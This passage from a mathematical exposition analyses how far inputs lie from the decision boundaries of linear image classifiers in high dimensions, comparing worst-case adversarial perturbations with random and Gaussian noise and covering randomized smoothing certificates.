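so the class with the largest inner product is also the class whose vector is nearest. The boundary between classes k and j is where (w_k − w_j)·x = 0. This is a great circle, and it lies midway between the two class vectors because its points are equally far from both. By the same argument as in flat space, the angular distance from an input in class k to the nearest change of class is

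min over j ≠ k of arcsin((w_k − w_j)·x / ||w_k − w_j||).

The nearest decision boundary can be with a class other than the one with the second-highest score. For example, if three class vectors lie on the unit circle at 0°, 40° and −60°, an input at −8° is in class 1. Class 2 has the second-highest score because its vector is 48° from the input, while class 3's is 52° away. But the boundary with class 2, at 20°, is 28° from the input, and the boundary with class 3, at −30°, is only 22° away.

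CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, classifies images this way. Its text encoder turns each class name into a class vector. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes the prediction layer as a linear classifier with normalised inputs, normalised weights and no intercept. A temperature multiplies every score by the same number, at most 100, so it affects neither the predictions nor the distances. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, averaging the text embeddings from 80 differently worded prompts for each class raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. An average of different unit vectors has length less than 1, so it must be rescaled to unit length before the formulas above apply. For example, the average of two unit vectors 60° apart has length 0.87.

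*Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) normalises both inputs and class vectors and scores each class by a negative multiple of the distance between them. Inner products would rank the classes identically but generally give different probabilities, because distance is a nonlinear function of the inner product. With squared distances, a suitable temperature would make the probabilities agree.

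### When lengths are unequal

If the class vectors differ in length, the two rules can disagree. Expanding the square again shows that the nearest class vector is the one with the largest value of

w_j·x − ||w_j||²/2.

A classifier that picks the nearest class vector is therefore linear, with an intercept that penalises long class vectors. The inner-product rule has no such penalty and favours a long vector wherever the inner product is positive.

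For w₁ = (2, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), the inner-product boundary between their directions on the unit circle is 63.4° from w₁, instead of the 45° that equal lengths would give. Under the distance rule, the boundary is only 21.3° from w₁. The input (0.8, 0.6) has inner products of 1.6 with w₁ and 0.6 with w₂, so the inner-product rule puts it in class 1, but the distance rule puts it in class 2 because it is 1.34 from w₁ and 0.89 from w₂. The distance rule's boundary is 2x₁ − x₂ = 1.5, or t = 0.67 after normalising. Because t is not zero, the boundary on a sphere in higher dimensions would be a small circle.

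Training often produces class vectors of unequal length. Pang and colleagues explain that the usual training loss tends to lengthen the vector of a class with many more examples than the others. *Coarse-To-Fine Incremental Few-Shot Learning* (2021), which adds classes to an existing classifier, reports that inner products are often biased towards the new classes. It normalises both features and class vectors to prevent this.

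It is harder to say whether normalisation also improves robustness. Pang and colleagues applied it to the last layer of networks trained on perturbed images (adversarial training) and added an angular margin to the training loss. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where attackers could change each pixel value by up to 0.031. For one standard training method, accuracy under a 500-step gradient attack rose from 51.6% to 57.6%, but accuracy under an attack aimed at the features rose only from 52.4% to 52.9%. The lowest accuracy under any single attack rose by 1.65 points (calculated from the reported accuracies), and some of that gain may come from the angular margin.

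Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, compared inner-product and distance-based classifiers. In the theoretical part, Wang considers the fraction by which a single class's score changes when the feature vector moves. In high dimensions, most class vectors are nearly perpendicular to the features, so their inner products are close to zero and even a small change is large relative to their values. In a standard network on ImageNet, features were on average 66.8° from the vector of their own class and 90.0° from the others. Wang concludes that inner-product classifiers are almost always more sensitive, which makes them better at separating similar classes but more vulnerable to attack.

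This fraction is a poor guide to robustness. Suppose a unit-length input turns so that its inner product with a unit class vector rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The inner product grows by 50%, but the distance shrinks by only 2.8%, from 1.342 to 1.304. Yet with unit lengths the two rules have identical boundaries, so any attack that succeeds against one also succeeds against the other. Wang acknowledges that normalisation makes the two forms equivalent and that the effect of sensitivity on the predicted class remains an open question.

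Wang took networks that were already adversarially trained, froze them, replaced the last layer with a distance-based one, and briefly trained the new layer on attacked images. The new layer's class vectors mix running averages over the training data with averages over the current batch, grouped by the original classifier's predictions. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by at most 4/255 on ImageNet.

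| Dataset | Networks | Gain in accuracy under attack, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 1.6 to 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 0.4 to 1.8 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 1.5 to 2.7 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unperturbed images fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points. To save computing time, Wang tested on only 2,500 CIFAR images, a quarter of the test set, and cut the number of attack steps from 100 to 40. At that sample size, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about one point. Testing both classifiers on the same images should reduce the uncertainty in the difference between their accuracies, but a gain of 0.4 points is still weak evidence.

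A plain distance-based layer, without the mixing, gave inconsistent results. It raised a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy under one attack by 4.6 points but lowered an ImageNet network's accuracy under attack from 58.3% to 55.1%. Replacing distances with inner products in the full method gave 55.3% on the same ImageNet network, so the distance rule did help there when combined with the mixed class vectors. Those vectors also depend on the other images in the batch, so the boundary moves from batch to batch and a single image has no fixed distance to it.

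## Averages and minima over data spread across a sphere

Suppose a homogeneous classifier has ||w|| = 1 and its inputs x are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere. The flat distance from x to the boundary is |s|, where s = w·x. The angular distance is arcsin |s|, and its average is only about 0.04% larger at d = 784. The sphere is rotationally symmetric, so the distribution of s does not depend on w, and one can choose axes that make s the first coordinate of x.

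### How w·x varies over the sphere

Consider the narrow belt of points whose first coordinate lies between s and s + ds. Its cross-section is a circle of radius √(1 − s²) when d = 3, and in general a sphere of that radius with d − 2 dimensions, so its size is proportional to (1 − s²)^((d−2)/2). The surface slopes relative to the axis w, which makes the belt wider than ds by a factor of 1/√(1 − s²). Multiplying the two, as *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (2023) does, gives a density proportional to (1 − s²)^((d−3)/2). The total probability must be 1, which fixes the constant:

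p(s) = c (1 − s²)^((d−3)/2), with c = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d−1)/2)).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

On a circle (d = 2) the exponent is −1/2, and the density is lowest at the boundary. At d = 3 the exponent is zero, so s is uniform between −1 and 1. For d ≥ 4 the density peaks at the boundary, and the peak sharpens as d grows. At s = 0.1 the cross-section has a radius of 0.995, 0.5% less than at the boundary. In three dimensions this makes the circle 0.5% shorter, but the belt of surface covering a small range of s is 0.5% wider, so the two effects cancel. At d = 784 the size of the cross-section is proportional to the 782nd power of its radius, and the density at s = 0.1 is 2% of its value at zero.

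The squared coordinates of x add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The same holds for the squared component of x along any fixed direction, including w, so the root-mean-square distance to the boundary is exactly 1/√d, or 0.036 at d = 784.

For small s, 1 − s² is close to e^(−s²), so in high dimensions the density is close to a multiple of e^(−ds²/2), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. *An Exponential Concentration Inequality for the Components of a Uniform Random Vector* (2025) calls the limiting statement the Maxwell–Poincaré–Borel lemma. The share of inputs within ε of the boundary is then about

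2Φ(ε√d) − 1.

At d = 784 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2Φ(2.8) − 1, or 99.5%. *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios* (2019) gives a bound of 3/(2d − 3) on the error of any probability computed from the normal approximation, which is 0.2 percentage points at d = 784. The approximation is poor in low dimensions. At d = 3, exactly 10% of the sphere lies within 0.1 of the boundary, while the formula gives 14%.

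*Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026) gives the exact probability that w·x is at most s as the regularised incomplete beta function evaluated at (1 + s)/2, with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2. This function is standard in statistical software. At d = 3 the probability reduces to (1 + s)/2.

### The mean and the median

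The average distance is the integral of |s| p(s). Because s(1 − s²)^((d−3)/2) is the derivative of −(1 − s²)^((d−1)/2)/(d − 1), the part of the integral from any τ ≥ 0 up to 1 is

∫ s p(s) ds = (m/2)(1 − τ²)^((d−1)/2), with m = 2c/(d − 1).

Setting τ = 0 gives m/2 for one half of the sphere, and the other half contributes the same amount, so m is the average distance. Since Γ((d+1)/2) equals (d − 1)/2 times Γ((d−1)/2),

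m = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d+1)/2)) ≈ √(2/(πd)).

*Symmetric Grothendieck inequality* (2020) gives a formula for every moment of |s|, and m is the first moment. At d = 3, Γ(3/2) = √π/2 and Γ(2) = 1, so m is exactly 1/2, which matches the mean of a distance uniform between 0 and 1. At d = 784, m is 0.0285, and at d = 3072, the number of values in a 32-by-32 colour image, it is 0.0144. The approximation is 8% too low at d = 3 and 0.03% too low at d = 784. Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, bound the integral that determines the constant c, and their bounds put m between 0.02850 and 0.02852 at d = 784 (arithmetic).

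Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its mean, so the median distance is about 0.674/√d, or 0.0241 at d = 784. A lemma in *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* (2024) implies that for every d ≥ 5 the median lies between 0.2/√d and 0.96/√d. The mean distance is about 18% above the median because a minority of inputs lie much farther from the boundary, and 57% of inputs are closer to the boundary than the mean distance.

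Real data need not follow these figures. Fawzi and colleagues measured an average of 0.08 for normalised digits, almost three times the average for data spread uniformly over the sphere in 784 dimensions.

### Bounds on the area of a cap

Proofs often need a guaranteed bound on the share of inputs beyond some distance τ. On one side of the boundary these inputs form the spherical cap where w·x ≥ τ. Fawzi and colleagues take their bounds from a textbook by Matoušek. For τ between √(2/d) and 1, the cap's share P of the sphere satisfies

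(1 − τ²)^((d−1)/2) / (6τ√d) ≤ P ≤ (1 − τ²)^((d−1)/2) / (2τ√d).

At d = 784 and τ = 0.1, the lower and upper bounds are 0.12% and 0.35%, and the true share is 0.25%. The bounds always differ by a factor of three.

By the quoted result, P is between 1/12 and 1/2 when τ is below √(2/d). The lower bound of 1/12 is slightly too high at the top of that range, where P is about 1 − Φ(√2) ≈ 0.079 in high dimensions. This mistake doesn't affect Fawzi and colleagues' argument, which uses only the weaker lower bound (1 − τ²)^d/12, about 0.011 at τ = √(2/d).

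A sharper upper bound follows from the integral above. Everywhere in the cap s/τ is at least 1, so inserting this factor can only increase the integral of p(s):

P ≤ (1/τ) ∫ s p(s) ds = m(1 − τ²)^((d−1)/2) / (2τ).

This gives 0.28% in the same example. Aubrun and colleagues state the same bound in different notation, along with the simpler P ≤ ½(1 − τ²)^((d−1)/2), which gives 0.98%. The simpler bound is exact at τ = 0 and tighter very close to it, where the first bound is useless because it divides by τ.

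Some published bounds are too loose for numerical work. Bignamini, Casini and Martinelli (2026), in *Asymptotic Behaviour for Isotropic Pearson Random Walks*, needed only a bound that shrinks fast enough as d goes to infinity. In this example, their bound allows up to 64% of inputs to lie more than 0.1 from the boundary on either side, but the true share is 0.5%.

### The smallest distance

Over the whole sphere the minimum distance is zero, because the boundary passes through the sphere. Over n random inputs it is positive with probability 1, but usually very small. The density of |s| at zero is 2c ≈ √(2d/π), so a single input lies within a small distance a of the boundary with probability about a√(2d/π). All n independent inputs lie farther away with probability

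(1 − a√(2d/π))^n ≈ exp(−na√(2d/π)).

The minimum therefore follows an exponential distribution, approximately, with mean

√(π/(2d)) / n.

For d = 784 and n = 1,000, the expected minimum distance is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, about 1/640 of the average distance. Both distances fall as the dimension d rises, but only the minimum depends on the number of inputs n, falling as more are tested.

| | d = 3 | d = 784 | d = 3072 |
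|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.5 | 0.0285 | 0.0144 |
| Median distance | 0.5 | 0.0241 | 0.0122 |
| Share within 0.1 | 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9999% |
| Expected minimum, n = 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Expected minimum, n = 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The d = 3 column uses exact values, including 1/(n + 1) for the expected minimum. The other columns use the formulas above.

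The minimum also varies widely between samples of the same size. Its distribution is approximately exponential, so its standard deviation is about equal to its mean. With d = 784 and n = 1,000, the middle 90% of minima range from 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of 58. A tenfold difference between the minima of two classifiers on separate test sets could easily be due to chance.

Inputs that are not independent, such as several crops of one photograph, need a weaker guarantee. *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) proves that a uniform input lies within a of the boundary with probability at most 2a√d. The probability that at least one of n such inputs lies that close is therefore at most 2an√d, whether or not they are independent. For d = 784 and n = 1,000, the smallest distance to the boundary exceeds 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ with probability at least 90%.

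These results assume that w does not depend on the inputs, but training makes w depend on the training inputs. Suppose 100 training inputs are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, with labels y₁ to y₁₀₀ equal to ±1. The weight vector w = (y₁x₁ + … + y₁₀₀x₁₀₀)/10 has length one and puts every input on the correct side at distance 0.1. If w is instead chosen independently of 100 random inputs at d = 784, the expected minimum distance is about 0.00045. Random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, since the dot product of two of them has the same distribution as w·x, so a classifier can achieve a minimum close to 0.1 on its training data whatever the labels are. The minimum over test inputs is a fairer measure of robustness because w was not fitted to them.

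### Moving the boundary off centre

With an intercept, the boundary is at w·x = t and the distance is |s − t|. Let t be positive, and let P now be the share of the sphere in the smaller class, where s > t. One can write |s − t| as (t − s) plus twice the amount, if any, by which s exceeds t. The average of s is zero, and the integral from the previous subsections supplies the rest:

average distance = t(1 − 2P) + m(1 − t²)^((d−1)/2).

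Moving the boundary outward by a small step takes it farther from the larger class and closer to the smaller one. The average therefore rises at a rate of 1 − 2P, the difference between the two shares. These are the values for d = 784 (arithmetic):

| Threshold t | Share in smaller class | Mean, all inputs | Mean, smaller class | Mean, larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0285 | 0.0285 | 0.0285 |
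| 0.05 | 8.1% | 0.0526 | 0.016 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.25% | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.100 |

At t = 0.1, the average distance to the boundary over all inputs is 3.5 times what it is at t = 0, but the few inputs left in the smaller class are, on average, less than half as far from the boundary as inputs are at t = 0. Once t exceeds 1, the boundary misses the sphere and the average distance equals t, which has no upper limit.

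The table groups inputs by predicted class, but grouping them by true class also shows the errors. If the true classes are the two halves of the sphere on either side of s = 0, the classifier with t = 0.1 gets nearly half of all inputs wrong. The mean signed distance is 0.0285 − 0.1 = −0.0715 for the true class +1 and 0.1285 for the true class −1. Errors in class +1 are visible in its negative average but not in the overall figure of 0.100. Reports should therefore give signed averages separately for each true class.

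### Which summary to report

Even for a classifier with no errors, we can infer little from the mean distance to the boundary about how many inputs an attacker can affect. Inputs distributed uniformly on the unit sphere at d = 784 have the same mean distance as a dataset whose inputs all lie exactly 0.0285 from the boundary. With a budget of 0.01, an attacker can change the output for 22% of inputs on the sphere and none in the other dataset. With a budget of 0.03, the attacker can change it for 60% of inputs on the sphere and all of those in the other dataset.

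A curve of robust error against ε shows the minimum, median and mean distances to the decision boundary. If the classifier makes no errors, the curve rises from zero at the minimum distance and crosses 50% at the median, and the area between the curve and the 100% line equals the mean. If the classifier makes errors, the curve starts at the error rate.

Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, split robust error in a similar way. They define the boundary volume as the share of inputs that a perturbation of length at most r can move to another class. Robust error is at most the boundary volume plus the ordinary error rate. For any linear classifier on standard normal data, the boundary volume is at most a constant times r, and the constant does not depend on the dimension. This is consistent with the crowding near the boundary described above,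 because standard normal vectors have lengths close to √d. At d = 784, a perturbation limit of 0.01 on the unit sphere therefore corresponds to r = 0.28, and in both cases 22% of inputs can be moved to another class.

The right figure to quote from the curve depends on what the figure will be used for. The values below are for the uniform sphere at d = 784 with t = 0 and no errors.

| Purpose | Summary | Value |
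|---|---|---|
| Defend against a known budget | Robust error at that ε | 22% at ε = 0.01 |
| Compare classifiers when the budget is unknown | Whole curve | 22% at 0.01, 60% at 0.03, 99.5% at 0.1 |
| Describe a typical input | Median | 0.0241 |
| Describe the least robust inputs | Low quantile | 5% of inputs are within 0.0022 |
| Guarantee every input on a fixed list | Minimum, with n | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ expected for n = 1,000 |
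| Compare with theory about averages | Mean for each class | 0.0285 |

A low quantile usually describes the weak inputs better than the minimum does, because it converges as the sample grows, while the minimum shrinks towards zero. The mean is the most stable of the three, with a standard error of 0.0007, or 2.4% of its value, over 1,000 inputs.

Robust error should also be reported by class. With the true classes again on either side of s = 0, the classifier with t = 0.1 has a robust error of 50% at a budget of 0.01, compared with 22% for the one with t = 0. At a budget of 0.1, the classifier with t = 0.1 still has a robust error of 50%, while the one with t = 0 has 99.5%. The off-centre classifier has the lower error at the larger budget only because it assigns almost every input to class −1 and its boundary is far from the inputs that belong there. Its robust error at that budget is almost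 100% for the true class +1 and zero for the true class −1.

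## Comparing the worst direction with random noise

A perturbation in the worst direction goes straight toward the decision boundary, while only a small part of a random perturbation's length usually counts toward reaching it, and that part shrinks as the dimension d grows. The noise radius is the largest length at which a random perturbation changes the classifier's output with probability at most q. In 2015 Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier and a fixed small q, the noise radius lies between two constant multiples of √d times the distance to the boundary.

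### The √d theorem

Let D = |f(x)| / ||w|| be the distance from x to the boundary, and let the perturbation be ηu, where η is its length and u is a random unit vector. If s is the component of u in the worst direction, the perturbation carries x a distance ηs toward the boundary. The output changes when s ≥ D/η. The vectors u that satisfy this form a spherical cap, so

probability of a change = P(D/η),

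where P(τ) is the share of the unit sphere with s ≥ τ.

Perturbations shorter than D never change the output. For longer ones, the probability of a change rises with η but stays below 1/2, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary. For any q between 0 and 1/2, exactly one τ satisfies P(τ) = q, and the noise radius is D/τ. Since this τ depends only on q and d, the noise radius for fixed q and d is the same multiple of D for every linear classifier and input.

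To bound the multiple, Fawzi and colleagues simplify the cap-area bounds from the previous section to

(1 − τ²)^d / 12 ≤ P(τ) ≤ 2e^(−dτ²/2).

Setting τ = D/η in the upper bound shows that a random perturbation of length η changes the output with probability at most 2e^(−dD²/(2η²)). This bound equals q when η = √d D / √(2 ln(2/q)), so the noise radius is at least that large.

By the lower bound, the probability of a change is at least (1 − D²/η²)^d / 12. This equals q when η = D / √(1 − (12q)^(1/d)), and any longer perturbation changes the output with probability above q, so the noise radius can be no longer than this. To bring out the factor √d, note that d(1 − (12q)^(1/d)) rises with d and equals 1 − 12q at d = 1. It is therefore never less than 1 − 12q. Combining the two bounds gives, for 0 < q < 1/12,

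√d D / √(2 ln(2/q)) ≤ noise radius ≤ √d D / √(1 − 12q).

The constants are the same for every input, so the inequalities also hold for averages over a dataset, which is the form used in the theorem. At q = 0.01 the constants are 0.307 and 1.066, so at d = 784 the noise radius is between 8.6 and 29.8 times the distance to the decision boundary. Before the last simplification, the upper bound is 19.2 times the distance.

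A sharper estimate follows from the normal approximation in the previous section, P(τ) ≈ 1 − Φ(τ√d). Setting this equal to q gives

noise radius ≈ √d D / Φ⁻¹(1 − q).

These are the multiples of D at d = 784 (arithmetic), with the upper bound in its unsimplified form:

| Failure probability q | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.6 | 12.0 | 19.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
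| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 8.3 |

Requiring failures to be ten thousand times rarer only halves the noise radius. When the allowed failure probability q is 0, the noise radius equals D, the distance to the decision boundary. No feasible number of random samples would reveal this, because even noise of length 2D changes the classification with probability below 10⁻⁴⁸.

The estimate fails in low dimensions. At d = 3 the share of the sphere beyond τ is exactly (1 − τ)/2, so q = 0.01 gives τ = 0.98 and a noise radius of 1.02D. The estimate gives 0.74D, which is impossible because the noise radius is never below D.

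### The 2015 measurements

Fawzi and colleagues tested the theorem on linear support vector machines and two kernel versions, whose boundaries are curved. They used two pairs of image classes. The first was the handwritten digits 4 and 5, with 2,000 training images and 1,000 test images, each shifted slightly at random. The second was airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, with 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. They scaled every image to length one. For each training image, they drew 500 random directions and searched for the largest perturbation length at which at most five of them (1%) changed the classifier's output. The ratios below are calculated from the reported results.

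| Images | Classifier | Test error | Average distance | Average noise radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12.1 |
| Digits | Quadratic kernel | 1% | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11.3 |
| Digits | Cubic kernel | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10.5 |
| Vehicles | Linear | 21.3% | 0.04 | 0.94 | 23.5 |
| Vehicles | Quadratic kernel | 15.3% | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24.3 |
| Vehicles | Cubic kernel | 15% | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22.3 |

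The digit images have 784 dimensions and the colour vehicle images have 3,072, so the estimate predicts ratios of 12.0 and 23.8 for the linear classifiers. The observed ratios are 12.1 and 23.5. Some of this agreement is luck, because rounding means the observed ratios could be anywhere from 11.4 to 13.0 for the digits and from 20.8 to 27.0 for the vehicles. Allowing five changes in 500 samples also makes the measured noise radius two or three per cent too large on average. The data still fit the estimate much better than they fit either end of the theorem's range.

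The classifier tolerates random noise almost as long as the digit image itself. If the classifier is homogeneous, such noise turns the image by about 44° on the sphere, while a turn of only 4.6° in the worst direction is enough to reach the boundary. The noise was also longer than the average distance to the nearest image of the opposite class, which was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the vehicles. The noise rarely changed the output because a random perturbation of length 0.94 in 3,072 dimensions typically moves the image only about 0.017 toward or away from the boundary.

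An artificial example in the same paper isolates the effect of dimension. Each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and the two classes also differ slightly in background brightness. A linear classifier separates them by total brightness. The brightness difference per pixel shrinks as the images grow, which keeps the distance to the boundary at 0.1. At d = 2,500, the noise radius is at least 15 times that distance, and the estimated radius is 2.15, or 21.5 times the distance.

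Fawzi and colleagues did not measure noise radii for a third kind of support vector machine, the kind with a radial basis function kernel. Such a classifier may assign small pockets of space to one class and everything else to the other. Random noise of any length may almost never move an input from outside the pockets into one, so the noise radius can be infinite even when the boundary is close.

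### The best direction in a random subspace

An attacker may be able to add only certain patterns to an image, in any combination. In 2016 Fawzi and colleagues modelled this case with a random m-dimensional subspace, the set of all linear combinations of m random vectors, and looked for the smallest perturbation in it that changes the classifier's output. When m = 1 the perturbation must lie along a single random direction, and when m = d it can point in any direction.

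For a perturbation r inside the subspace, w·r equals w_S·r, where w_S is the projection of w onto the subspace. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument for the flat distance then applies with w_S in place of w, and the smallest perturbation has length |f(x)| / ||w_S||. The squared length of w_S is the sum of m squared components of w in random perpendicular directions. Each averages ||w||²/d, so ||w_S|| is about √(m/d) ||w||, and the smallest perturbation is about

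√(d/m) D.

At d = 784, an attacker with 49 random patterns needs a perturbation about four times the minimum, and one with 196 patterns needs about twice the minimum. If the number of patterns is 1% of d, the factor is 10 for any d.

The theorem also limits the variation around this value. For a single boundary and any δ between 0 and 1, the ratio to D lies between √(d/(mβ₂)) and √(d/(mβ₁)) with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where

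β₂ = 1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m

and β₁ is the larger of δ^(2/m)/e and 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m))). At δ = 0.05 and m = 250, this puts the ratio between 0.90 and 1.13 times √(d/m) with probability 90%. At m = 1 the limits are 0.31 and 33 times √d. Much of that width is unavoidable, because some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary. By the normal approximation at d = 784, the middle 90% of random directions reach the boundary at between 14 and about 450 times D.

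The result extends to a curved boundary if the curve is gentle enough. Suppose the boundary near x is part of a sphere of radius R. At a distance a from the point nearest x, it has bent away from its tangent plane by about a²/(2R). The best perturbation in the subspace meets the plane about √(d/m) D from x, where the bend is about (d/m)D²/(2R). This is small compared with D only if D/R is well below 2m/d. Fawzi and colleagues define R for a general boundary as the radius of the largest ball that fits against it on either side, taken at the boundary's most sharply curved point. Their condition is

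D/R ≤ 0.2 β₁ m/d.

If it holds for all sufficiently near classes, the linear limits still apply, but the lower one is multiplied by 0.875 and the upper one by 1.45. The probability guarantee is also somewhat weaker.

For m = 0.01d and β₁ close to 1, the condition requires a radius of at least 500D. For a single random direction at d = 784 and δ = 0.05, the required radius works out to over four million times D, so the theorem guarantees little about purely random noise unless the boundary is almost flat. The factor √(d/m) was accurate in experiments on four image networks, where the average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 times √(d/m) for subspaces from d/4 down to d/100 dimensions. In two-dimensional slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes met, although such slices do not measure R, as acknowledged in the paper.

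The same paper gives an example of a message hidden in an image, made by combining shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with d/m about 228. The message was imperceptible but changed the predicted class to "pineapple". The theorem does not cover this example because the patterns were not random vectors.

### Gaussian and other noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent normal number with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. The change in the score is then exactly normal with standard deviation σ||w||, and the output changes with probability

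μ = Φ(−D/σ).

This formula is exact and does not depend on d. Solving for the distance gives D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the form used in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). In the paper's example, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary at distance 0.23. The dimension instead affects the length of the noise, which is about σ√d. For the same σ, this length is 0.17 in three dimensions, less than the distance to the boundary, and 5.54 in 3,072 dimensions, more than 20 times that distance.

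Real noise is often correlated, as when a change in lighting brightens neighbouring pixels together. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, consider Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that the variances of all coordinates add up to 1. They ask how far such noise can be scaled up before it changes the output with probability q. For a linear classifier the exact answer is

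(||w|| / ||√Σ w||) × D / Φ⁻¹(1 − q).

The paper's theorem replaces 1/Φ⁻¹(1 − q) with simpler bounds. At q = 0.01, the exact value is 0.43, and the lower and upper bounds are 0.33 and 1.10.

If the variance is spread equally over all coordinates, the first factor is √d, or 28 at d = 784. If a tenth of the total variance lies along w, the factor is only about 3.2, so the √d advantage depends on the noise having no special relation to the classifier. The factor is still about √d when the same total variance is spread evenly over a random m-dimensional subspace, but an attacker who chooses the best direction in that subspace reduces the factor to √(d/m).

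Franceschi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs by adding noise only to nearly white pixels. For a standard network and q = 0.15, they predicted that the ratio to D would lie between ½√d and 2√d. The ratio mostly stayed in this range across 30,000 images, but it could exceed the upper limit for images with many white pixels. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise is not independent of the direction of the boundary.

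They also studied noise drawn uniformly from other shapes. If each pixel changes by an independent uniform amount between −η and η, the standard deviation per pixel is η/√3. When the classifier gives weight to many pixels, the score change is again close to normal, and the largest tolerable η is about √3 D/Φ⁻¹(1 − q), or 0.74D at q = 0.01. Rounding pixel values to a few levels produces roughly this kind of error. In the same paper, most of 8,000 ImageNet photographs kept their predicted class when stored with about 3 bits.

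### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a vote over noisy copies of an input into a guarantee about the worst direction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier and define a smoothed one, which outputs the class that the base classifier most often assigns to x plus Gaussian noise. With two classes, if the winning class receives a share p of the vote, no perturbation shorter than

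σΦ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed classifier's output.

To prove this, fix a perturbation δ and consider how small the winning class's share could become around x + δ. At a point z, the noise density centred on x + δ divided by the density centred on x is

exp((δ·(z − x) − ||δ||²/2) / σ²),

which increases only in the direction of δ. The winning region has probability p around x. To have the least possible probability around x + δ, it must consist of the points where this ratio is lowest. Those points form a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The share of the vote at x + δ is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ||δ||/σ), which stays above one half as long as ||δ|| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

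The worst possible base classifier is thus a linear one, and for a linear classifier the certified radius equals the distance D to the boundary. The winning class's share of the vote is p = Φ(D/σ), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p) = D for any σ. The earlier input (3, 2), with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, is 2.4 from the boundary. With σ = 2, its class gets 88.5% of the vote, Φ⁻¹(0.885) is 1.2, and the certified radius is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. With σ = 1, the share is 99.2% and the radius is again 2.4. Smoothing also leaves a linear classifier's predictions unchanged, because the class on x's side of the boundary always gets more than half the vote.

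In practice, a program estimates p from a finite sample and must use a lower confidence limit, so the choice of σ matters. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, the 99.9% lower limit on p is 0.99993 and the certified radius is 3.81σ. For the input above, whose true distance to the boundary is 2.4, σ = 0.1 would therefore give a certified radius of at most about 0.38. With σ = 2.4, 84.1% of the copies are expected to receive the same class as the input, and the certified radius would be about 2.36 with the same sample size (arithmetic).

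For a neural network, a larger σ lowers accuracy, because the base classifier must recognise noisier images. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of predictions as correct at radius 0.5, and the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unperturbed images. With σ = 1, they certified 12% at radius 3, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 44%.

### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

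Probabilistic robustness requires a classifier's output to be stable under all but a small fraction q of the allowed perturbations. Robey (2024) devotes a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* to training for this property as a way to balance average-case and worst-case performance.

For perturbations of length ε in uniformly random directions, an input fails this test if the classifier gets it wrong or its noise radius is below ε. For a linear classifier, the share of failures is therefore the ordinary robust error at a smaller budget, about

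εΦ⁻¹(1 − q)/√d.

At d = 784 and q = 0.01, this smaller budget is one twelfth of ε. If ε stays fixed as d grows, the budget shrinks to zero, and so does the accuracy a classifier must give up to meet it.

A model with two normal classes shows the difference. The class means are at +2 and −2 along one axis, the standard deviation is 1 in every coordinate, and 90% of inputs belong to class +1. The best linear classifier puts a threshold on that axis. For a budget ε, the threshold with the lowest robust error is ln(0.1/0.9) / (2(2 − ε)), because the attacker can move each class ε closer to the other. The figures below are calculated for q = 0.01 and ε = 1.

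| Training aim | Effective budget | Threshold | Error on unperturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | −0.549 | 1.22% |
| Probabilistic robustness, d = 784 | 0.083 | −0.573 | 1.22% |
| Robustness to the worst direction | 1 | −1.099 | 1.92% |

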